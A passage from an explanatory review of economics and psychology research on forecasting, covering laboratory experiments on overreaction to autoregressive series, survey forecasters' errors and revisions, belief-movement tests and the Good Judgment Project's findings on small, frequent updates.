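By this measure, people's average response does better than the linear rule on the more persistent series. At a persistence of 0.6, the loss from overreaction is 10%, compared with 17% from the best constant learning rate. At 0.8, the losses are 3% and 10%.

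The noise in people's forecasts was much larger than the bias. Afrouzi and colleagues report that even the models that best fitted individual forecasts of the next value predicted those forecasts with a mean squared error of about 496, while the shocks to the series had a variance of only 400. The optimal forecasts were even further from people's answers, so people's own mean squared error must have been more than double the minimum. Participants scored an average of 2,004 points, when a rational forecaster could expect about 2,800. Some of the noise may consist of stable differences between people, who could each be following a consistent rule of their own.

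### Telling people how the series works

Afrouzi and colleagues tested whether people overreact because they do not know what kind of series they are watching. They gave the task to 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science. They told 110 of the students that the series was autoregressive and showed them the equation, but not the values of μ and ρ. At a true persistence of 0.2, the implied persistence was 0.65 for the students who were told this and 0.56 for the others. At 0.6, the figures were 0.88 and 0.86. Neither difference was statistically significant.

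The students still had to estimate the mean and the persistence, but the chart contained enough data for that. A standard regression on the visible values produced nearly optimal forecasts. Other researchers have also found overreaction. In 2011, Stian Reimers and Nigel Harvey found that people's forecasts implied too much persistence when the true persistence was low. Their 2,434 participants saw 50 past values from series with a persistence of 0, 0.4 or 0.8.

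Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, also gave people the exact values in the equation. In their experiment, 124 students at the University of Osaka forecast series with a mean of 75 and a persistence of either 0 or 0.6. The equation and its values stayed on the screen, and the students had to answer questions about them correctly before starting. In each round, they forecast the current value, which they had not yet seen, and the next one. Half of them also received a noisy private signal of the current value.

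With a persistence of 0 and no signal, the best answer to both questions was always 75, but the students kept changing their forecasts. When they raised their forecast of the current value by one unit, they raised their forecast of the next value by 0.64 on average. This slope should equal the persistence, and it was too high for 29 of 30 students. When the persistence was 0.6, the slope was 0.76. With private signals, the slope was 0.54 for a persistence of 0 and 0.68 for a persistence of 0.6.

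Duffy and colleagues conclude that people overestimate persistence, but their measure differs from the one in the table above and is harder to interpret. Anything that raises both of a person's forecasts in the same round increases the slope, such as a passing mood or a belief that the mean has risen. The slopes therefore show that people who know the exact process, and have passed a test on it, still fail to give the optimal forecast, but not that the students misjudged persistence in particular.

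Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave Afrouzi and colleagues' task to six language models released in 2023 and 2024. Three larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made nearly optimal forecasts one period ahead. Three smaller ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overreacted as people do, especially when persistence was low. The larger models also overreacted when forecasting five periods ahead. Telling them that the series was autoregressive made their one-period forecasts worse, but had made little difference to people's forecasts. Much more capable models have replaced all six, so the results may not apply to current models.

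### Which rule describes the forecasts

Afrouzi and colleagues compared several models that economists use for expectations, including adaptive expectations, which is the linear rule. They fitted a single learning rate to all the series and got 0.83.

Another was diagnostic expectations, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, use to explain overreaction by individual economic forecasters. It draws on Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness. In this model, people exaggerate the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. The forecast is

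optimal forecast + θ × (optimal forecast − optimal forecast of the same value one period earlier)

The fitted θ was 0.34, which would mean that people react 34% too strongly to each surprise. But if persistence is zero, the latest value does not change the optimal forecast, so there is no reaction to exaggerate.

The next table shows the persistence these fitted values imply. For comparison, the last column uses a simpler rule, which puts every forecast halfway between the optimal forecast and the latest value.

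| True persistence | People | Adaptive expectations | Diagnostic expectations | Halfway rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forecasts under adaptive expectations vary too little with the true persistence, because the learning rate is the same in every series. Forecasts under diagnostic expectations and constant-gain learning vary too much. In constant-gain learning, people keep re-estimating the equation of the series and give less weight to older data. The fitted weights fell by about 6% per period, too slowly to produce the strong overreaction at low persistence. People adapted to the series they were watching, but only about half as much as they should have.

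Adaptive expectations did much better when judged by individual forecasts instead of average responses. Their mean squared error was 495.7, practically the same as the 496.0 of the model that Afrouzi and colleagues prefer. One possible reason is that adaptive expectations use each person's previous forecast, which contains information about that person's habits.

People do not seem to have used the linear rule with a different learning rate in each series, because their forecasts did not weight older values as the rule would. With a persistence of 0 and a learning rate of 0.45, the linear rule would give the latest three values weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.14, but the weights Afrouzi and colleagues estimated from people's forecasts were 0.45, 0.03 and 0.00. With a persistence of 0.8, they estimated a weight of 1.03 on the latest value and −0.15 on the one before it, whereas the linear rule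 never gives a negative weight. People responded strongly to the latest value and sometimes slightly extrapolated the latest change, but they did not average over recent values as the linear rule does.

### A mistaken mean or a mistaken persistence

Afrouzi and colleagues explain the overreaction by a cost of using past data. In their model, people know the persistence but have to estimate the long-run mean. The latest value comes to mind without effort and serves as a first estimate, with variance V. Using older values improves the estimate but takes effort. Let w be the weight that the latest value keeps in the final estimate of the mean, so that the variance of the final estimate is w × V. For a forecast h periods ahead, the person chooses the w that minimises

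(1 − ρ^h)² × w × V + ω × (w^(−γ) − 1) / γ

The first term is the expected squared error from misjudging the mean, which has a weight of 1 − ρ^h in the forecast. The second is the cost of effort, where ω sets its size and γ sets how steeply it rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (ω / (V × (1 − ρ^h)²))^(1/(1+γ))

unless this is above 1, in which case the person looks no further than the latest value. If the true mean is 0, the average forecast is then

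(ρ^h + (1 − ρ^h) × w) × latest value

When persistence is high, the mean hardly affects the next value, so people put little effort into estimating it, and getting it wrong does little harm to their forecasts. When persistence is low, they put in more effort, but not enough to make up for the greater importance of the mean.

The model fits the average responses much better than adaptive or diagnostic expectations do. The mean squared gap between its implied persistence and people's was 0.002, compared with 0.035 for adaptive expectations and 0.069 for diagnostic expectations. But the halfway rule, which involves no trade-off between effort and accuracy, also has a gap of about 0.002. Forecasts of the next value are therefore weak evidence that people make this trade-off.

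Forecasts further ahead are a better test of whether people misjudge the mean or the persistence. In the earlier series, with a mean of 0, a persistence of 0.6 and a latest value of 40, people's average response of 0.85 corresponds to a forecast of 34 for the next value. Someone could arrive at 34 by using a persistence of 0.85, or by using the right persistence and believing the mean is 25.

| Forecaster | Next value | Tenth value ahead |
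|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 24 | 0.2 |
| Believes the persistence is 0.85 | 34 | 7.9 |
| Believes the mean is 25 | 34 | 25.1 |

Errors caused by a mistaken belief about the mean of a series grow with the forecast horizon, while those caused by a mistaken belief about its persistence fade at long horizons. Afrouzi and colleagues collected forecasts two, five and ten periods ahead and found that overreaction was stronger at the longer horizons. No single mistaken belief about persistence could explain both a person's short-term and long-term forecasts. The costly-recall model, fitted only to forecasts of the next value, closely predicted the longer-horizon forecasts. The standard version of diagnostic expectations predicted too little overreaction at these horizons, though Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) have since proposed a variant in which overreaction increases with the horizon.

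The noisy-memory model of Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues predicts the same pattern across series, but only when people cannot see the past data. Here the data were on the screen, so the model applies only if people relied on their memory of the series instead of looking back along the chart. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that people can keep only a few items in mind at once, even when the rest are in front of them, which would make the limit one of attention more than of storage.

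Afrouzi and colleagues reduced the overreaction by directing people's attention elsewhere. In one condition, they drew a red line across the chart at zero, the true mean. In another, people had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Each change reduced the overreaction in forecasts of the next value by about two thirds.

The model fits the results of two later tests less well. If people overreact only because they do not know the mean, telling them the mean should eliminate the overreaction. When Afrouzi and colleagues told people that the mean was zero, overreaction fell by only a fifth to a third, depending on the method, and neither reduction was significant at the 5% level. The Osaka students, who also knew the mean, made similar errors. People may have disregarded what they were told, or some of the overreaction may have another cause.

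The second test varied pay, because people who save effort at the expense of accuracy should put in more effort for a higher reward. More than 400 people each made forecasts for 40 rounds at a high rate of pay and 40 at a low rate. Their scores were about the same at both rates, and the results make it unlikely that higher pay reduced overreaction by more than about 15%. The difference in pay may have been too small to matter, but the experiment does not support the idea that people were choosing how much effort to put in.

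### Inferring a state and forecasting an outcome

People in urn experiments mostly underreact, while people who forecast a series overreact. These tasks differ in many ways, so in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) compared the two kinds of question using the same evidence. Participants learned that a firm was either good or bad and saw how much its share price had grown in one month. Growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones, with a known amount of random variation. In one part of the experiment, participants gave the probability that the firm was good, and in another they forecast its growth in the next month.

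The two questions have the same numerical answer. If the firm has a 57% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.57 × 100 + 0.43 × 0, or 57. But in the discussion-paper version, participants underreacted in 61% of the answers about the firm's type and overreacted in 24%. They underreacted in 40% of the growth forecasts and overreacted in 54%.

Much of the difference came from a few shortcuts. When people judged the firm's type, 30% of their answers repeated the prior probability. When they forecast growth, 22% of their answers stayed at the prior, and another 20% were exactly 100 after a good signal or 0 after a bad one, as if the signal were conclusive. A further 12% repeated the observed growth.

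These shortcuts can produce errors in opposite directions. For example, suppose good and bad firms are equally common, monthly growth has a standard deviation of 100, and observed growth is 80. The likelihood ratio in favour of a good firm is e^0.3, or 1.35, so the correct percentage probability and the correct growth forecast are both 57. If 30% of people stay at 50 and the rest give the correct probability, the average is 55, which is an underreaction. If 22% of people forecast growth of 50, 20% forecast 100, 12% forecast 80 and the rest are correct, the average forecast is 67. This is an overreaction, because the average moves from 50 by more than twice the correct amount.

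The people who take shortcuts in this example do not move part of the way towards the observation, as the linear rule would predict, but the average of many such answers can look like gradual adjustment. The implied persistence of 0.45 in Afrouzi and colleagues' series might also be an average over different responses. It probably doesn't come just from mixing two types of people, because the typical person's implied persistence was similar to the pooled figure. But the same person could copy the latest value in some rounds and ignore it in others.

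Difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the gap. Fan and colleagues found that most people could work out the expected growth when they had the probabilities. The gap also changed little when people were shown their earlier judgment of the firm's type while they made the forecast.

People seem to start from whichever available number looks most like the answer they have to give. A growth figure resembles a growth forecast more than it resembles a probability. When the researchers reworded the task to make the growth figures look more like the answer to the question about the firm's type, people used those figures more often to answer it, and the gap between their forecasts and their answers about the firm's type narrowed. The gap also narrowed when people estimated growth in an earlier month instead of a future one, mainly because fewer of them repeated the observed figure.

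### Forecasts that change the outcome

In all these experiments, people's forecasts had no effect on the series. In a market, forecasts often affect prices, because people who expect a higher price may buy more now and push the price up. Cars Hommes and colleagues have studied this in "learning-to-forecast" experiments, in which a computer calculates each price from the participants' forecasts.

In a 2009 study by Peter Heemeijer, Hommes, Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra, groups of six people forecast a price for 50 periods. With positive feedback, as in a market for shares, the price was

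60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a small shock

With negative feedback, the plus sign before 20/21 became a minus. This resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price grow more and drive the price down. With either sign, 60 is the only forecast that would be correct, apart from the shock, if everyone made it.

The linear rule gives very different results in the two markets. Suppose there are no shocks, and everyone forecasts 70 and updates with a learning rate of 0.5.

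| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Price when everyone forecasts 70 | 69.5 | 50.5 |
| Prediction error | −0.5 | −19.5 |
| Next forecast | 69.8 | 60.2 |
| Forecast after ten updates | 67.9 | 60.0 |

With negative feedback, a wrong forecast leads to a large error, so people correct it at once. With positive feedback, a wrong forecast that people share nearly comes true, so they have little reason to change it. In the experiment, prices under negative feedback soon settled near 60. Under positive feedback, prices in most groups stayed away from 60 for long periods, and prices often rose and fell in slow waves.

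The linear rule explains why prices return slowly under positive feedback, but not why they overshoot. In the example, the forecast moves steadily down towards 60 and never passes it. For prices to oscillate, at least some people must expect recent price changes to continue. Mikhail Anufriev and Hommes later reproduced both steady and oscillating prices with a model in which people switch among four simple rules, favouring those with the smallest recent errors. One of the four is the linear rule, and two others extrapolate recent trends.

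If everyone else in the positive-feedback market were forecasting 70, a newcomer would predict well by forecasting close to 70 too. The most accurate rule therefore depends on the rules other people use, and a group can have small prediction errors without having found the right price.

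## Records of forecasters outside the laboratory

Individual economic forecasters usually overreact to news, while the average of their forecasts usually underreacts. In political forecasting tournaments, beliefs move about 20% more than they should, and the most accurate forecasters make frequent, small revisions. Researchers cannot tell from these records which rule forecasters use, because private information and random error can produce much the same patterns.

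### Regressing errors on revisions

In a survey, researchers do not know what evidence a forecaster had. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found a way around this in 2015 by treating forecasters' own revisions as a measure of their news. The method needs two forecasts of the same outcome made at different dates, such as forecasts of next spring's inflation made this summer and this autumn. The researcher then estimates the slope b in

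outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + remaining error

Rational forecasters know how much they have just revised their forecasts, so their revisions cannot predict their errors, and b should be zero. A positive b indicates underreaction and a negative b indicates overreaction. Suppose that a is zero and someone has just raised a forecast from 2% to 3%. The outcome will average 3.5% if b is 0.5, which means the forecast rose too little, and 2.8% if b is −0.2, which means it rose too much.

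Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to average forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of about 40 forecasters that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. The slope was 1.2 for inflation. Across 13 economic variables, it averaged about 0.7 and was significantly positive for eight.

Bordalo and colleagues also ran the test on individual forecasts. They added the Blue Chip survey of about 40 financial institutions, for 22 series in all, and used forecasts three quarters ahead. The slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series for the average forecast but negative in 14 for individual forecasts, eight of them significant at the 5% level. The table gives some examples.

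| Series | Slope, average forecast | Slope, individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| AAA corporate bond rate | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

Overreaction by individuals was not universal. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, individual forecasters underreacted too.

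### How both signs can hold at once

The average forecast can underreact even when every forecaster overreacts, provided they see different news. Suppose next year's growth will differ from its normal rate by an amount with mean zero and variance 1. Each forecaster sees a private signal equal to this amount plus independent noise, also with variance 1. Half of the variation in a signal is noise, so the rational forecast of the amount is 0.5 times the signal.

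If everyone uses 0.6 instead, each person overreacts, and the slope for individual forecasts is −0.17. But if growth turns out to be 2 points above normal, the noise in the signals cancels out and they average 2, so the average forecast is 1.2, which is 0.8 points too low. The slope for the average forecast is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. In this example, the two slopes have opposite signs for any weight between 0.5 and 1.

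Even rational forecasters with a weight of 0.5 would produce an average forecast with a slope of 1, and no individual could correct this error without seeing the other forecasters' signals. A positive slope for the average forecast is therefore poor evidence that individuals update too slowly.

The forecasters seem to respond to different news. In every series, fewer than 80% of them revised in the same direction in most quarters. They also revised often. The share who left a forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next ranged from almost none for housing starts to 23% for the federal funds rate. Laboratory participants who reported their beliefs with a slider left them unchanged much more often.

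Bordalo and colleagues fitted their model of diagnostic expectations to these surveys and estimated that forecasters overreact to news by about 50% on average.

### Slow at first, too strong later

A single slope averages over everything that happens after a piece of news. In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) instead followed the average forecasts of unemployment and inflation quarter by quarter after the main shocks to each. The forecasts responded too little at first and later overshot, predicting larger and longer-lasting effects than the shocks had.

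Angeletos and colleagues attribute this to private information and to forecasters' tendency to overestimate how long shocks persist. Suppose a shock raises unemployment one percentage point above normal, and 80% of the deviation carries over from each quarter to the next, but forecasters believe 95% does. They see only noisy private signals of the current level and give each new signal a weight of 0.4. The average forecast then changes as follows.

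| Quarters since the shock | Average forecast for the next quarter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

At first, forecasters cannot tell whether their signals reflect a real change or noise. After several signals they recognise the change, and then their main error is expecting it to last too long.

The linear rule produces a similar pattern without private information. If everyone saw the true level and used a learning rate of 0.5, their successive forecasts would be 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.58 for the same outcomes of 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Angeletos and colleagues reject this explanation because individual forecasts are usually less sluggish than the average, and they should be equally sluggish if people were slow to abandon their old forecasts. Other people's past revisions also help predict a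 forecaster's errors, as they should if information is private.

### Persistence and horizon

Bordalo and colleagues found stronger overreaction in less persistent series. Afrouzi and colleagues repeated the test with forecasts one quarter ahead and got the same result. They also applied it to stock analysts' forecasts of company sales. Analysts underreacted for most companies, but the slope was again lower where sales growth was less persistent.

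This resembles the pattern in laboratory forecasts of a series, but several theories predict it. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, the individual slope is

−θ(1 + θ) / ((1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²)

where θ is the degree of exaggeration and ρ the persistence. For θ = 0.5, the slope rises only from −0.33 to −0.30 as persistence goes from near 0 to 1, so the model predicts a weak relationship unless θ also varies between series.

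The linear rule predicts a much stronger relationship. For a forecaster who has a learning rate of 0.5 and gives the same forecast for every future quarter, the slope for forecasts one quarter ahead is 1.5ρ − 0.5. The slope is −0.5 when there is no persistence (ρ = 0) and 1 for a random walk (ρ = 1). The direction of the relationship therefore does not favour diagnostic expectations over the linear rule.

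Overreaction also seems stronger over longer horizons, as it was in the laboratory. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, examined analysts' forecasts of three- to five-year earnings growth for S&P 500 companies. Between 1982 and 2018, upward revisions tended to precede disappointing growth, even when forecasts were averaged across analysts. By contrast, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and co-authors had found that individual analysts underreact when forecasting earnings one year ahead.

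### What survey data leave open

The test needs no record of the forecaster's information, but it works badly when a series has little persistence. A nearly rational forecaster then hardly revises, so there is little variation from which to estimate the slope. In Afrouzi and colleagues' simulations, the estimates became very imprecise when persistence was below 0.5, where overreaction should be greatest. The slope also depends on the previous forecast, not only on the response to the latest news, so it does not directly measure how far someone overreacted.

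Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true process that generates the outcomes. Interest rates fell for much of the period that Bordalo and colleagues studied, and for most rates the average forecast was 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points too high. A forecaster in the 1980s could have used the available evidence well without foreseeing such a long decline. An analyst looking back over the whole period can find regularities in the errors that nobody could have known at the time.

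Forecasters may also care about more than accuracy. Those who want to stand out may exaggerate their private information, which looks like overreaction, while those who want to stay close to the consensus will appear to underreact. Bordalo and colleagues found overreaction both in the Blue Chip survey, which names its forecasters, and in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters, so reputation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In their later article, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer add that people's reported expectations usually match their decisions; for instance, companies plan to invest more when their chief financial officers are more optimistic about earnings.

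Random error is harder to rule out. If a forecast happens to be too high by chance, the latest revision is too high and the outcome falls short of the forecast. This pushes the slope below zero even if the forecaster responds to news correctly. For a rational forecaster whose reports contain independent noise with variance n, and whose genuine revisions have variance v, the slope is

−n / (v + 2n)

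Noise with half the standard deviation of the genuine revisions gives a slope of −0.17, which is typical of the individual estimates.

Noise can also make the average and individual slopes differ in sign. Under the linear rule with a learning rate of 0.5 and a persistence of 0.8, the slope without noise is 0.7 for everybody. If each report contains independent noise with the same variance as the genuine revisions, the individual slope falls to −0.1. In the average of 40 forecasts, the noise almost cancels out and the slope is still 0.64. Private information is therefore not the only possible reason for the difference, which weakens the case against the linear rule.

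Bordalo and colleagues checked whether noise explained the negative slopes by using the forecast revision for one quarter to predict the forecast error for another. The slopes were still negative, which rules out typing mistakes and other errors that affect one number at a time as the explanation. But a forecaster who is unusually optimistic one day may raise the forecasts for every quarter, and this check would not detect that.

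### A test for changing probabilities

For one-off events such as elections, it can be hard even to say what a Bayesian should believe. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) compared 401 predictions of when a wave of COVID-19 would peak with a Bayesian model of how long events last. The 39 forecasters could follow the daily case counts, but there was no obvious way to include them in the model. Orr provisionally concluded that the model was incomplete.

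Augenblick and Rabin (2019; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of rational updating that does not require knowing the correct answer. They define the movement of a belief as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a probability π as π(1 − π), which is largest at one half. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

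The proof is short. If a belief changes from π to π′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

For a Bayesian, the expected value of the revised belief π′ is the current belief π, so the right-hand side averages zero. Summing the steps extends the result to any number of revisions.

For example, suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. The belief starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

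A belief that keeps swinging without becoming more certain is therefore suspect. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, a Bayesian's total movement exceeds 2.07 less than 5% of the time. A forecaster who swings between 30% and 70% thirteen times exceeds that threshold.

The size of the excess depends on the kind of mistake. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who receive 20 signals that are 75% accurate and then learn the truth. With a weight of 1.25 on the evidence in the log-odds rule, their beliefs moved 27% too much, and with a weight of 0.75 they moved 27% too little. Underweighting the prior had a larger effect. A weight of 0.95 on the prior produced 14% too much movement, and a weight of 0.85 produced 66% too much. A person who underweights both, as people in urn experiments do, could show a normal amount of movement because the two errors offset.

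The next table gives the results for three sets of real forecasts. A ratio of 1 is what Bayes' rule predicts.

| Source of the probabilities | Number of probabilities | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| People in a political forecasting tournament | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm for baseball games | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market for sports | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

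The tournament data cover 3,408 people and 291 events. About 64% of the forecasters moved their forecasts too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second, so it seems to be a fairly stable habit.

Random error adds movement without reducing uncertainty, so it could explain the excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the error would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which they consider implausibly large. Mistakes in entering a number may not be that large, but inconsistencies in judging the same evidence could be.

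The other two ratios are closer to 1. FanGraphs estimates a team's chances from the results of past games in similar situations, and may ignore details in one inning that it used in another. In the betting market, removing trades smaller than 1% of the average size reduced the ratio to 1.01. Market prices combine the judgments of many people, which may cancel out some individual errors.

### Frequent, small updates

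The tournament forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used more than 400,000 of the project's forecasts on almost 500 questions to study how accurate people update. The researchers measured how often people changed a forecast, how far they moved it, and how often they entered the same number again. Someone who enters 25%, confirms it, then moves to 45% and later to 9% has made two changes averaging 28 percentage points.

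The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Less skilled ones tended to confirm their first judgments or to make rare, large changes. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent updaters looked at more information and that their forecasts improved over time. They also found that people who made small changes scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, and that their advantage came from better initial forecasts.

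*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strength of these relationships among 990 forecasters from the same project over three seasons. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with making smaller updates, 0.52 with making more forecasts per question, and 0.70 with the previous season's accuracy. These figures partly reflect activity, because the measure of accuracy also depended on how many questions people answered. For the accuracy of single forecasts, which depends much more on luck, the correlations were 0.13 for smaller updates and 0.09 for more forecasts per question.

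The project also ran an experiment, giving an hour of training in prediction to about half of its forecasters, chosen at random. The researchers reported in Scientific American that the trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate. But the training may also have improved accuracy in other ways, so this does not prove that smaller updates were the cause.

### Bias, information and noise

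In 2021, Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers divided the project's forecasting errors into three parts: bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the rest. De Silva and Thesmar used a similar division for company analysts.

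Noise can worsen a forecaster's score as much as bias does. The tournament scored each forecast by twice the squared distance between 1 and the probability given to the correct answer, so lower scores were better. Suppose the evidence justifies 70%. Someone who always answers 90% adds 0.08 to their expected score, and so does someone who answers 50% or 90% with equal probability. The second person's answers average 70%, so a study that measured only average error would not detect the noise.

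According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog post on the study, most known ways to improve forecasts work mainly by reducing noise. Training reduced it slightly. Putting people in teams reduced it much more. Teams also improved people's information in the short term and reduced bias over longer periods. The project's "superforecasters", the top 2% each season, had much the same advantages as teams.

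Reducing noise would make updates smaller and more accurate, because a noisy forecaster's answer changes partly for no reason each time they reconsider a question. This noise would also add to excess movement in the tournament and make the slopes for individual economic forecasts more negative.

### Do small updates point to a linear rule?

The small steps in the tournament results are consistent with a linear rule with a low learning rate, but also with a Bayesian who checks the news often. For a question that starts at 50%, the squared changes in a Bayesian's forecast have an expected sum of 0.25, counting the final jump to 0% or 100%. That sum corresponds to about 35 points per step if there are two equal steps, and 10 points per step if there are 25.

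Paying attention also improves the score directly, because the tournament carried each forecast forward until the person changed it. Suppose the evidence justifies 60% for the first half of a question and 10% for the second, and the event does not happen. A forecaster who notices the change at once and moves to 10% scores 0.37 on average, while one who never revisits the initial 60% scores 0.72, even though both interpreted the early evidence equally well.

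Attention cannot fully explain the link between small updates and accuracy, since Atanasov and colleagues found that update size predicted accuracy even after controlling for how often people updated. Better starting points may explain much of the rest. A Bayesian who can justify an initial forecast of 10% has an expected total movement of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one who starts at 50%. Some forecasters may therefore make small updates because they knew more at the start, which fits the finding that people who made small updates had better initial forecasts.

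It is unclear how to apply the linear rule to these questions. In the laboratory, forecasters see an outcome after every prediction and can move their next prediction towards it. A question about whether a president will leave office by a certain date has only one outcome, at the end. To follow the rule before then, a forecaster would have to turn each news report into a number between 0 and 1 and move the forecast towards that number. Testing whether forecasters do this would require a record of which reports each person read and when, to see whether the influence of old reports fades as the rule predicts.
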